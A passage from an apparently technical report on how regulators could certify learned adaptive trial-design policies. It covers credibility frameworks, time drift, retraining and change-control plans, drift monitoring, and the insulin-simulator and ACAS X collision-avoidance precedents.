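Under V&V 40, the sponsor first states the question the model will help answer and the model's *context of use*, meaning the exact role it will play. The sponsor then judges the risk of relying on the model by how much the decision depends on it and how much harm a wrong decision could do, and must provide stronger evidence when the risk is higher.

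The evidence has three parts. *Verification* checks that the software solves its equations correctly. *Validation* compares the results with real measurements. An *applicability* assessment determines whether those measurements are relevant to the intended use. In the yield example, the simulator would pass verification, as well as validation at the two ends. It should fail on applicability because the certificate is about the middle.

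ICH uses similar ideas in M15, its guideline on models in drug development, which it released as a draft in November 2024. Under M15, sponsors should write an analysis plan for the model and then a report on the results. They should also consider how much a decision depends on the model and what would happen if the decision were wrong.

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI models that produce evidence for decisions about drugs. It has seven steps: define the question, define the context of use, assess the risk, plan how to establish credibility, carry out the plan, document the results and decide whether the model is adequate. In one of its examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model predicts which trial participants have a low risk of it and can go home after a dose instead of staying for observation. The risk of relying on this model is high because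 its prediction alone determines who goes home, and a mistake could kill someone.

A sponsor certifying a learned design policy would have to go through this process twice, once for the network and once for the test simulator. If simulation is the only evidence that the network is safe, the decision depends heavily on the simulator, and a wrong approval could harm patients. Both are reasons to require the strongest level of evidence.

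The frameworks leave the sponsor and the regulator to agree on how closely simulated results must match real ones. For a learned policy, they also need to agree on which settings to check. A simulator can be accurate at 99% of settings and still be inadequate, because a policy trained on a model with the same error could choose the remaining 1% every time.

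## When the world or the policy changes after approval

A simulator that matches reality at approval can become inaccurate later. Patients enrolled in a trial's third year may be healthier than those enrolled in its first, doctors may get better at a new operation, and a laboratory instrument may slowly lose its calibration. Statisticians call such changes *drift*. The policy can change too, if its developers retrain it or it retrains itself.

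### How drift can look like a drug effect

Suppose a new treatment and a control are equally effective. Both work in 30% of the first 100 patients and in 50% of the next 100, because general care has improved. The policy splits the first 100 patients equally. The new treatment happens to be slightly ahead, so the policy gives it 80 of the next 100. If each group responds at exactly the expected rate from then on, and we ignore the small early lead, the results are:

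| | First 100 patients | Next 100 patients | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatment | 15 of 50 (30%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 55 of 130 (42%) |
| Control | 15 of 50 (30%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |

The new treatment appears six or seven points better only because more of its patients enrolled late, when success rates were higher. If the policy always gives 80% of the later patients to whichever arm is ahead, the usual test gives a false positive for the new treatment in about 13% of trials, compared with about 2.5% when the success rate is steady.

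Comparing the arms within each period removes the bias, because the difference between them is zero in both periods. The comparison is less precise, because 80 patients in one arm and 20 in the other provide only 64% as much information as 50 in each. The 200 patients therefore provide about as much information as 164 would in a trial with equal allocation throughout.

A combination test makes this correction automatically if the allocation stays fixed within each stage, because the same trend then affects both arms. Re-randomisation tests also protect against drift. The exact test and the likelihood-ratio test described earlier do not, because they assume that the shared response rate is constant throughout the trial.

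Limiting the policy's actions also helps. If it could go no further than 60:40, the false-positive rate in the example would be about 4%.

A sponsor could instead add drift to the simulations as another nuisance parameter. The certificate for the 100-patient trial needed 322 simulated response rates. If the size of a steady rise also needed 322 values, the grid would have about 100,000 points and require ten billion simulated trials. At ten milliseconds each, these trials would take over three years on one processor, or 12 days on 100. The certificate would still cover only steady rises and not, for example, a sudden jump.

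Some learned policies can't respond to drift. A network whose only inputs are running totals can't distinguish an arm's early failures from its late ones, so it can't learn to discount old results.

### What simulations of drift have found

Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017), in *Response‐adaptive designs for binary responses*, simulated trials in which all treatments had the same success rate, which rose gradually during the trial. They point to BATTLE-1, a lung cancer trial that recruited patients from 2006 to 2009. Its later patients included more smokers and more people who had already received the control treatment.

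In one set of simulations, 100 patients entered a two-arm trial in groups of ten, and the success rate rose from 30% to as much as 54%. The table gives false-positive rates for a test at the 5% level, some of them from a summary by Robertson and colleagues.

| Allocation rule | No trend | Rise of 24 points |
|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | About 5% | About 5% |
| Rule that limits failures while preserving power | Just above 5% | Just above 5% |
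| Thompson sampling, which favours the arm more likely to be best | About 9% | Almost 15% |
| Forward-looking Gittins index, which aims for the most successes in the trial | 5% | Almost 25% |

The rules that favour the leading arm most strongly are the most affected, and even a rise of eight points substantially increased their false positives. In trials with three arms, the trend did not affect a version of the Gittins rule that always gave the control at least its equal share. A developer could impose the same minimum on a learned policy in code.

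Villar and colleagues also tested ways to correct the analysis. With a re-randomisation test, the Gittins rule's false-positive rate stayed below 5% even with the largest trend. But when there was no trend, the test reduced the rule's power from 81% to 61% in a 150-patient trial of a treatment that raised the success rate from 30% to 70%. Equal allocation had 99% power.

Including the trend in a regression model lost less power than the re-randomisation test did. When the success rate rose by 16 points during the same trial, the regression had 74% power and the re-randomisation test had 60%. However, the regression used the correct shape for the trend, which a real analyst might not know.

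Recording the cause of the drift and adjusting for it can also help. In one three-arm simulation, patients with a certain biomarker responded better, and their share of new patients rose from 50% to 95%. Adjusting for the biomarker reduced the Gittins rule's false-positive rate from about 17% to about 6%.

Robertson and colleagues expect trends mainly in long trials and in epidemics, and note that little research has estimated their size. A sponsor therefore has limited evidence for choosing how much drift to simulate.

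### What the draft guideline asks for

ICH treats time trends as perhaps the most serious concern about changing the allocation in response to results. It expects the sponsor to consider how long the trial will last and how likely care or patients are to change, for instance during a fast-moving epidemic. It suggests combination tests, with only one or a few changes of allocation, and re-randomisation tests, but warns that re-randomisation tests may make the trial less powerful than one with fixed allocation.

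The adaptation can itself cause drift if doctors guess which treatment is ahead and enrol different patients. ICH asks sponsors to report any notable change in patients, enrolment, adherence or dropout after an interim analysis, and to discuss unexpected differences in results between stages.

A policy that adapts after every patient has no natural stages to compare, so the sponsor would have to divide the trial into blocks and keep the allocation probabilities constant within each.

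### When the policy retrains itself

One response to a changing world is to retrain the policy on data from the experiment. In the *Step-DAD* test described earlier, the fixed network gained almost no information when the hidden source was far from its expected position, but a network retrained partway through still gained some.

If the network is retrained during the experiment, the regulator has not reviewed the new version. The simplest solution is to freeze the weights for the whole experiment and give up the benefit of retraining. The alternative is to certify the updating procedure. Its specification would have to include when retraining happens, how the program estimates the posterior, how many updates it makes and how it generates random numbers. Every simulated trial would have to include the retraining.

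In *Step-DAD*, about a minute of retraining was enough to help. With one such retraining per trial, simulating 100,000 trials would take 69 days on one graphics processor. Repeating this at each of 322 response rates would take 61 years, or about three weeks on 1,000 processors. Longer or repeated retraining would increase these times in proportion.

*Step-DAD* evaluated its retrained networks on 16 histories, compared with 2,048 for the fixed ones. Sixteen were enough to show an average improvement in information gain, but too few to learn much about rare failures. Even if none of 16 retrained networks did anything harmful, the true failure rate could be as high as 17%.

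The sponsor needs far fewer simulations if the final test is valid for any policy. Simulating three scenarios with 10,000 trials each would take about three weeks on one processor. Limits coded outside the network still apply after every update.

The timing of the update matters too. In *Step-DAD*'s test with ten measurements, retraining helped most after the eighth measurement and hardly at all after the first. An update that late can affect only the last two measurements, so it also has less opportunity to do harm.

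### Approving changes in advance

US law already lets the FDA approve some changes to medical devices in advance. Since December 2022, a manufacturer has been able to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. The agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025.

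The 2024 guidance covers updates that people make and those that software makes automatically. A plan has three parts, which could be adapted for a dose-finding network that a company uses in a series of trials:

| Part of the plan | Possible contents for a dose-finding network |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Developers may retrain the weights after each trial, but may not change the inputs, the available doses or the final test |
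| Modification protocol | The retraining code, new simulations in agreed scenarios, and the pass marks from the original certificate |
| Impact assessment | The risk that a new version causes more toxic reactions, and the limits that reduce this risk |

According to the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, a manufacturer can make a change without a new application only if the plan describes the change and the manufacturer follows the plan's methods and meets its performance criteria. Otherwise, the manufacturer must check whether the change requires a new application, as it would without a plan.

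The law also makes it harder for performance to decline through a series of small changes. A manufacturer can sometimes get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before any changes made under the plan. A similar rule would make sense for learned policies, because if each version could have one percentage point less power than the previous one, ten updates could reduce power from 80% to 70%.

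Sponsors can't simply use these plans in drug trials, because the FDA's guidance is for devices and excludes the drug part of products that combine the two. A trial sponsor would have to put the retraining plan in the protocol instead. ICH defines adaptive designs as those with changes planned in advance, so it might accept planned retraining as part of the design.

Testing also differs. The guidance says device makers should test an AI model on data not used in training, generally from different sites, but a design policy has to be tested largely in simulation. If the developers retrain the policy because patients have changed, they also need to update the test simulator. If the plan allowed them to change both without review, the same mistake could enter the policy and its test. The plan should therefore require a new review whenever the simulator changes.

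There is little experience with devices that update themselves. Healthcare Dive reported that an FDA official said in November 2024 that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, although it had authorised plans for other AI devices. For now, a learned policy that changes only between trials is closer to existing practice than one that updates during a trial.

### Watching for drift

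During the experiment, the sponsor could monitor:

- the response rate on the control arm, compared with the certified region
- the mix of patients, the speed of enrolment and the share of missing results
- how often outcomes fall outside the ranges predicted by the test simulator
- how often the policy reaches one of its limits, compared with the simulated trials
- the policy's output for a stored set of histories, which should never change if the weights are frozen

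The last check is fast and catches accidental changes, such as a software update that alters the network's calculations. Running 1,000 stored histories at ten milliseconds each takes ten seconds.

The response rate is harder to monitor. Even without drift, the overall rate rises when the policy sends more patients to a better treatment. If 30% of patients respond on the control and 50% on the new treatment, moving from equal allocation to 80:20 in favor of the new treatment raises the overall rate from 40% to 46%. The monitor should therefore look at the control arm alone. This requires access to results by treatment, which ICH recommends restricting to the monitoring committee and an independent group of statisticians.

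Suppose the certified region covers control response rates from 20% to 50%. A simple running score can detect a rate above 50%. The score starts at zero. Each response on the control arm adds two points and each non-response subtracts three, but the score never falls below zero. A score of 26 triggers an alarm.

At a response rate of 50%, the score falls by half a point per patient on average, so it rarely rises for long. At 70%, it rises by half a point per patient on average. The score can't go below zero, so a long period of low response rates doesn't delay the alarm if the rate later increases. Statisticians call this a *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, test.

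The table shows how long the alarm takes on average, starting from a score of zero.

| True control response rate | Control patients before an alarm | Total patients if the control gets half | Total patients if the control gets a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (edge of the region) | 1,080 | 2,160 | 5,400 |
| 60% | 128 | 256 | 640 |
| 70% | 44 | 88 | 220 |
| 80% | 25 | 50 | 125 |

If the true response rate is 50%, an alarm is false because the trial is still inside the region. With 50 control patients, false alarms occur in fewer than 5% of trials at that rate, and less often at lower rates. A lower threshold would give faster warnings but more false alarms.

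In a 100-patient trial with equal allocation, a control rate of 70% would typically trigger the alarm only near the end, and a rate of 60% would usually not trigger it at all. Detection is slower if the policy gives the control fewer patients, and waiting for outcomes delays it further. The monitor is much more useful in a long trial, or in a laboratory that uses the same policy for hundreds of experiments.

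This monitor would also usually miss the drift in the opening example, because the response rate rises from 30% to 50% and never leaves the region. The sponsor could add a test for change over time, but adaptation weakens that test too. In a 100-patient simulation by Villar and colleagues where the success rate rose by 24 points, a regression detected the trend 40% of the time under equal allocation and 18% of the time under the Gittins rule. Choosing a final test that remains valid under drift is therefore safer than relying on detecting the drift.

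### What to do after an alarm

The safest immediate response is usually to stop adapting and assign the remaining patients equally among the treatments. A program can do this before anyone decides whether the alarm is real. Going back to an earlier version of the network would be riskier, because that version also learned from conditions before the change.

The committee can then investigate. If the control response rate really is outside the certified region, the sponsor can run new simulations there, as the FDA would require if mortality in the completed trial was unexpected. Leaving the region isn't always disastrous, since the false-positive rate just outside it was about 3.1% in the adaptive trial that Yang and colleagues studied. But the policy should resume only if the protocol allowed this in advance. If the new simulations show a serious risk of harm, or if equal allocation would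 itself be unsafe, the trial should stop.

The original simulations have to include the monitor and the response to an alarm, because alarms depend on the results. Suppose two treatments both work in 20% of patients, at the lower edge of the region. After 25 patients on each arm, an alarm sounds if at most one control patient has responded. If it sounds, the investigators stop the trial and apply the usual test to the 50 patients.

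A false alarm occurs in only 2.7% of these trials, but it occurs when the control has done poorly by chance, which makes the new treatment look good by comparison. In 44% of the trials stopped by a false alarm, the test declares the new treatment better. These false positives occur in 1.2% of all trials, nearly half of the 2.5% allowance. A simulation of the policy without its alarm would not show where they came from.

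Continuing with equal allocation would dilute the unlucky start with new data. Alternatively, the protocol could rule out a finding of effectiveness in any trial stopped by an alarm, which would prevent these false positives but reduce power. The sponsor can compare the two options by simulation before the trial begins. Adding the monitor to the simulator takes a few lines of code and almost no computing time.

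## Insulin controllers and aircraft collision avoidance as precedents

Regulators have allowed two kinds of automated policy to be used with people largely because of how they performed in simulation. One doses insulin for people with diabetes, and the other tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Like an experimental-design policy, each takes in measurements and returns the next action, though neither is meant to learn about an unknown process.

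### Virtual patients instead of animals

People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose (sugar), so they must take it as a drug. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels over years. Too much can push glucose below 70 mg/dL, which is more urgent because the brain runs on glucose and can store only a few minutes' supply.

An *artificial pancreas* doses insulin automatically. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a program called the controller calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. Developers used to test controllers on animals before trying them on people. In January 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal tests. Three months later it allowed a human trial based entirely on simulated tests, according to *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*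 (Cobelli, 2022). The University of Virginia said this cut development time from several years to six months.

*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the simulator. Its equations follow glucose from the stomach through the gut into the blood and tissues, and insulin from the skin into the blood. Each virtual patient is a set of 26 numbers for these equations, such as how strongly insulin acts on the liver. There are 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The simulator also models the pump and the sensor, including the sensor's delay, calibration errors and random noise. According to *Diabetes Technology*, it can simulate a day of automatic dosing for one patient in under two seconds, so a day for all 300 takes under ten minutes.

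The model relied on unusually detailed data from 204 healthy people. Researchers gave them meals containing chemically labelled glucose, which made it possible to estimate how fast glucose entered and left the blood as well as how much was there. But they had no equally reliable data on people with diabetes. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto et al., 2014) reports that the developers kept the variation found among healthy adults and changed some of the averages. They then adjusted the averages again to represent adolescents and children.

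Kovatchev and colleagues report three checks against real patients. The simulator reproduced the range of insulin effects seen in children and adults, glucose readings from a study of children, and readings from adults after researchers had deliberately lowered their glucose.

The FDA's decision was narrower than approving a finished product. Kovatchev and colleagues call simulation "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials". The simulator only had to be a better guide than animal tests. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that it was, because a small animal study can't show how much patients differ.

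Even so, 300 patients is a small sample for detecting rare harm. If a controller harms none of them, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the rate of harm among patients drawn from the same model. For the 100 children alone, the bound is 3%.

Developers in one large research consortium sent their controllers for official testing to an outside centre, which held a full copy of the simulator and told them whether each controller had passed, failed or needed revision. Cobelli counts 140 submitted versions from about 16 projects, or roughly nine per project. Outside testing protects against selective reporting by developers. But if each revised version is tested on the same virtual patients, a project can still end up with a controller that works better on those patients than on others.

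### Where the simulator was wrong

Visentin (2016), in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*, compared the simulator with 24 adults who each ate dinner and breakfast on two visits, 96 meals in all. For each meal, Visentin gave all 100 virtual adults the same food and insulin as the real patient and kept the one whose glucose curve best matched the patient's. This is an easier test than prediction because Visentin chose the virtual patient after the result was known. The table also includes a revised version of the simulator from 2013.

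| | Real patients | 2008 simulator | 2013 simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average glucose (mg/dL) | 157 | 156 | 157 |
| Episodes of high glucose | 72 | 61 | 67 |
| Episodes of low glucose | 37 | 19 | 32 |
| Share of time with low glucose | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |

The 2008 version of the simulator got average glucose almost exactly right but produced only about half as many episodes of low glucose as real patients had. Low glucose is the harm a controller is most likely to cause by giving too much insulin, so a controller could have looked safer in simulation than it was.

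Dalla Man and colleagues describe the correction. Insulin lowers glucose more strongly once glucose falls below a certain level, and the original equations left this out. No choice of the 26 numbers could have reproduced the effect, so the model was misspecified in the sense defined earlier. The 2013 version added the effect, along with glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. It still differed from the real patients, but it now overestimated the time spent with low glucose, which is the safer error for a test.

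The FDA had accepted both versions only for a single meal, because each virtual patient's response to insulin stayed constant all day, whereas a real patient's can change between breakfast and dinner. In Visentin's comparison, no virtual patient could match the same person at both meals. *UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) extended the model to a full day ten years after the FDA first accepted it.

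A related simulation method has had similar trouble with low glucose. In *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data*, Villa-Tamayo, Colmegna and Breton (2024) used patients' data from a trial of two dosing systems to build a virtual copy of each patient. They then simulated each copy on the system whose data they hadn't used to build it. For one system, simulated glucose was in the target range 84.9% of the time, compared with 84.3% for real glucose. For the other, the figures were 76.6% and 77.4%. But the simulated and real times below the target range failed the equivalence test.

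Researchers have also tested learned controllers on versions of the simulator. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* combines a reinforcement learning network with a conventional method that predicts glucose and plans doses. Its experiment used ten virtual adults and ten virtual children in an open-source version of the simulator. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* tested reinforcement learning on simulated patients.

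These experiments can't show how the networks would do in people. A controller that harmed none of the 20 virtual patients could still harm up to 14% of similar patients. If a simulator underestimates how often glucose falls too low, training a network on it will favour larger doses than are safe.

### A rule for pilots in a table

Large passenger aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. TCAS has so many written rules that engineers have trouble predicting the effect of changing one. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, therefore supported a replacement called ACAS X, which uses a table of numbers calculated by a computer instead of written rules.

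*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains the calculation. For vertical advice, the table describes an encounter by five quantities: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft could meet. A probability model predicts where the aircraft might be a second later, allowing for unexpected manoeuvres and pilots who respond slowly. The calculation assigns a large penalty to collisions and a small one to alerts.

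*Dynamic programming* starts at the moment of a possible collision, where the penalties are known, and works backwards. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 10 for an alert. With no alert, the chance of a collision is 2%, so the expected penalty is 20. Telling the pilot to climb reduces the chance to 0.5%, for an expected penalty of 5 plus 10 for the alert, or 15, so the system should issue the alert. If the chance without an alert were only 0.8%, the expected penalty would be 8, less than the penalty for the alert alone, so the system should not issue one. The computer makes this comparison for every situation, then repeats it for the second before.

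The calculation covers as many as 10 million situations and took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. The resulting table is too large to read line by line, but engineers can plot parts of it. One plot surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years by showing that ACAS X sometimes delays its alert when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, because it may be clearer a few seconds later which aircraft will end up higher. The engineers could find and explain this behaviour because the rule uses only a few quantities. A policy that uses 30 earlier measurements would be much harder to plot.

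### Testing on simulated encounters

The test encounters came from a different model, fitted to radar recordings. The data behind such models grew from 1,683 encounters at 12 radar sites in an early model to 427,367 at 134 sites (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008). According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), the newer models learn how quantities such as speed and altitude depend on each other, then generate new encounters with the same patterns.

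Engineers also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters. Replay works better here than in a clinical trial. If ACAS X advises a climb where TCAS advised nothing, engineers can use physics to predict the aircraft's new path fairly well, and they have a recording of the other aircraft's path. However, the other pilot might have reacted to the climb and flown a different path.

The main measure of failure was a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In the tests reported by Kochenderfer and colleagues, the risk was 9.0% of the risk with no system when aircraft used TCAS and 4.8% when they used ACAS X, a reduction of nearly half. ACAS X also issued 40% fewer alerts. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports reductions in risk of 17% to 54% across different sets of encounters, so the size of the benefit depended heavily on the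 test simulator.

ACAS X did worse than TCAS in one common situation. When aircraft approached parallel runways, it issued 2,783 more alerts, an increase of more than a third. Because these approaches are rarely dangerous, the engineers had left them out of the model they used to calculate the table. They discovered the problem because they had included such approaches in the tests, and would have missed it if they had tested the table only on encounters from that model.

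Near collisions are so rare that most runs in an ordinary simulation are safe encounters. Engineers can use *importance sampling*, which simulates dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then weights the results to correct for the difference. If one type of encounter makes up one in 10,000 real encounters but half of the simulated ones, each failure of that type counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimate is still right on average, provided the encounter model gives the real frequencies correctly.

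*Adaptive Stress Testing* uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely sequences of events that end in a near collision.

The developers tested ACAS X in flight as well as in simulation. Katz and colleagues report that during development, test aircraft flew 279 scripted encounters, which the team used to check the simulator and find faults. These flights could not measure the collision risk, because the pilots always kept a safe distance. Even 279 realistic encounters without a failure would only put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. ACAS X then flew across the United States for nine months, which showed that the engineers needed to change some of its warnings and its tracking of other aircraft.

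RTCA, which writes US standards for aviation equipment, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. DO-385A is the current standard for the large-aircraft version, and manufacturers follow the FAA's order TSO-C219 to build compliant equipment. Manufacturers receive the finished table instead of writing their own version of the rules, so every aircraft can use the same frozen policy.

### The neural-network version

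The tables take up a lot of memory, so researchers have trained neural networks to imitate them, notably for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu can also issue instructions to turn, based on seven quantities such as distance, direction and speed. According to Katz and colleagues, these networks were among the first that researchers tried to verify mathematically.

Researchers might check, for example, that a collision-avoidance network always advises climbing when both aircraft are flying level and the other aircraft is below. Proving this would not show how often aircraft collide, because that also depends on what pilots do and which encounters occur.

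The network is also easier to judge than most learned design policies because it imitates a known table. Engineers can compare its output with the table at every entry, then concentrate on inputs that fall between entries. A network trained by deep adaptive design usually has no table to match. ACAS X is a precedent for approving a computed rule that is too large to read, but not for approving a neural network. Katz and colleagues expect systems that use neural networks to need new regulatory processes.

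### What made the simulations credible

Four conditions helped in both cases. The table compares them with a trial of a new drug and with two kinds of experiment that developers repeat more often.

| | Insulin dosing | Collision avoidance | One trial of a new drug | Repeated laboratory test | Routine dose-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data for the simulator | Detailed measurements of 204 people | Hundreds of thousands of encounters | Mostly data on the control treatment | Many earlier runs | Trials of other drugs |
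| Length of one episode | A meal or a day | About a minute | Often years | Hours or days | Months |
| Visible failure | Low glucose | Near collision | Harm, but usually not a false positive | Wrong result on a known sample | Toxic reaction, but often not a wrong dose |
| Feedback after deployment | Frequent sensor readings | Automatic report of each alert to climb or descend | One result | Results from every run | One trial at a time |

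A single experiment on an unknown process lacks most of these conditions. The shortage of data is partly unavoidable, because if researchers could already simulate the new drug accurately, they wouldn't need the trial. But the simulator only has to cover the drug's plausible effects and model the rest of the trial accurately, including how often control patients respond and how quickly patients enrol. Earlier trials may provide good data on both.

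A policy is also harder to check when its episodes are long. ACAS X starts afresh with each encounter, while a trial's early choices can affect its results years later. Length alone doesn't make simulation impractical, though. In the 100-patient trial, a table could replace a tally-based network, and it would have fewer than half as many entries as the ACAS X calculation has situations.

Visible failure is harder to replace, because a false positive looks just like a real discovery, whereas everyone can see that two aircraft have nearly collided. The error may come to light only if other researchers repeat the trial. Feedback from real trials therefore can't show whether the policy's false-positive rate is below 2.5%, which is another reason to use a final test that is valid for any policy.

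### Experiments that come closer

Suppose a laboratory uses a learned policy many times a week to compare the strength of two chemical samples. It has plenty of past measurements to build a simulator, and it can create cases with a known answer. If it splits one sample in two and has the policy compare the halves, any difference the policy's final test reports is a false positive.

In 2,000 such runs, a false-positive rate of 2.5% would produce about 50 false positives. Seventy or more would be a clear warning, because chance alone would produce that many less than 1% of the time. The laboratory can also dilute a sample by a known amount to check the policy's power. These checks use real equipment, so they can reveal errors that the simulator shares with the world model, but they don't cover a new type of chemical that behaves differently.

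Routine dose-finding for cancer drugs partly resembles these precedents. The trials are designed alike, investigators can see toxic reactions, and earlier trials show which relationships between dose and toxicity are plausible. But each drug is new, and investigators may never learn whether they chose the best dose, because they can't give every dose to enough patients.

Feedback also accumulates slowly. Suppose a certificate puts the average number of serious toxic reactions at seven per trial, and the number varies between trials with a standard deviation of three. A company would need about 56 trials, or about 2,000 patients at 36 per trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true average of eight. Few companies would collect that much evidence alone, but several could pool their results if they all used the same frozen network. Aviation authorities and researchers already collect reports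 from many airlines' aircraft this way. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a message whenever they issue an instruction to climb or descend, and earlier reports from TCAS helped the designers of ACAS X find and remove unnecessary alerts.
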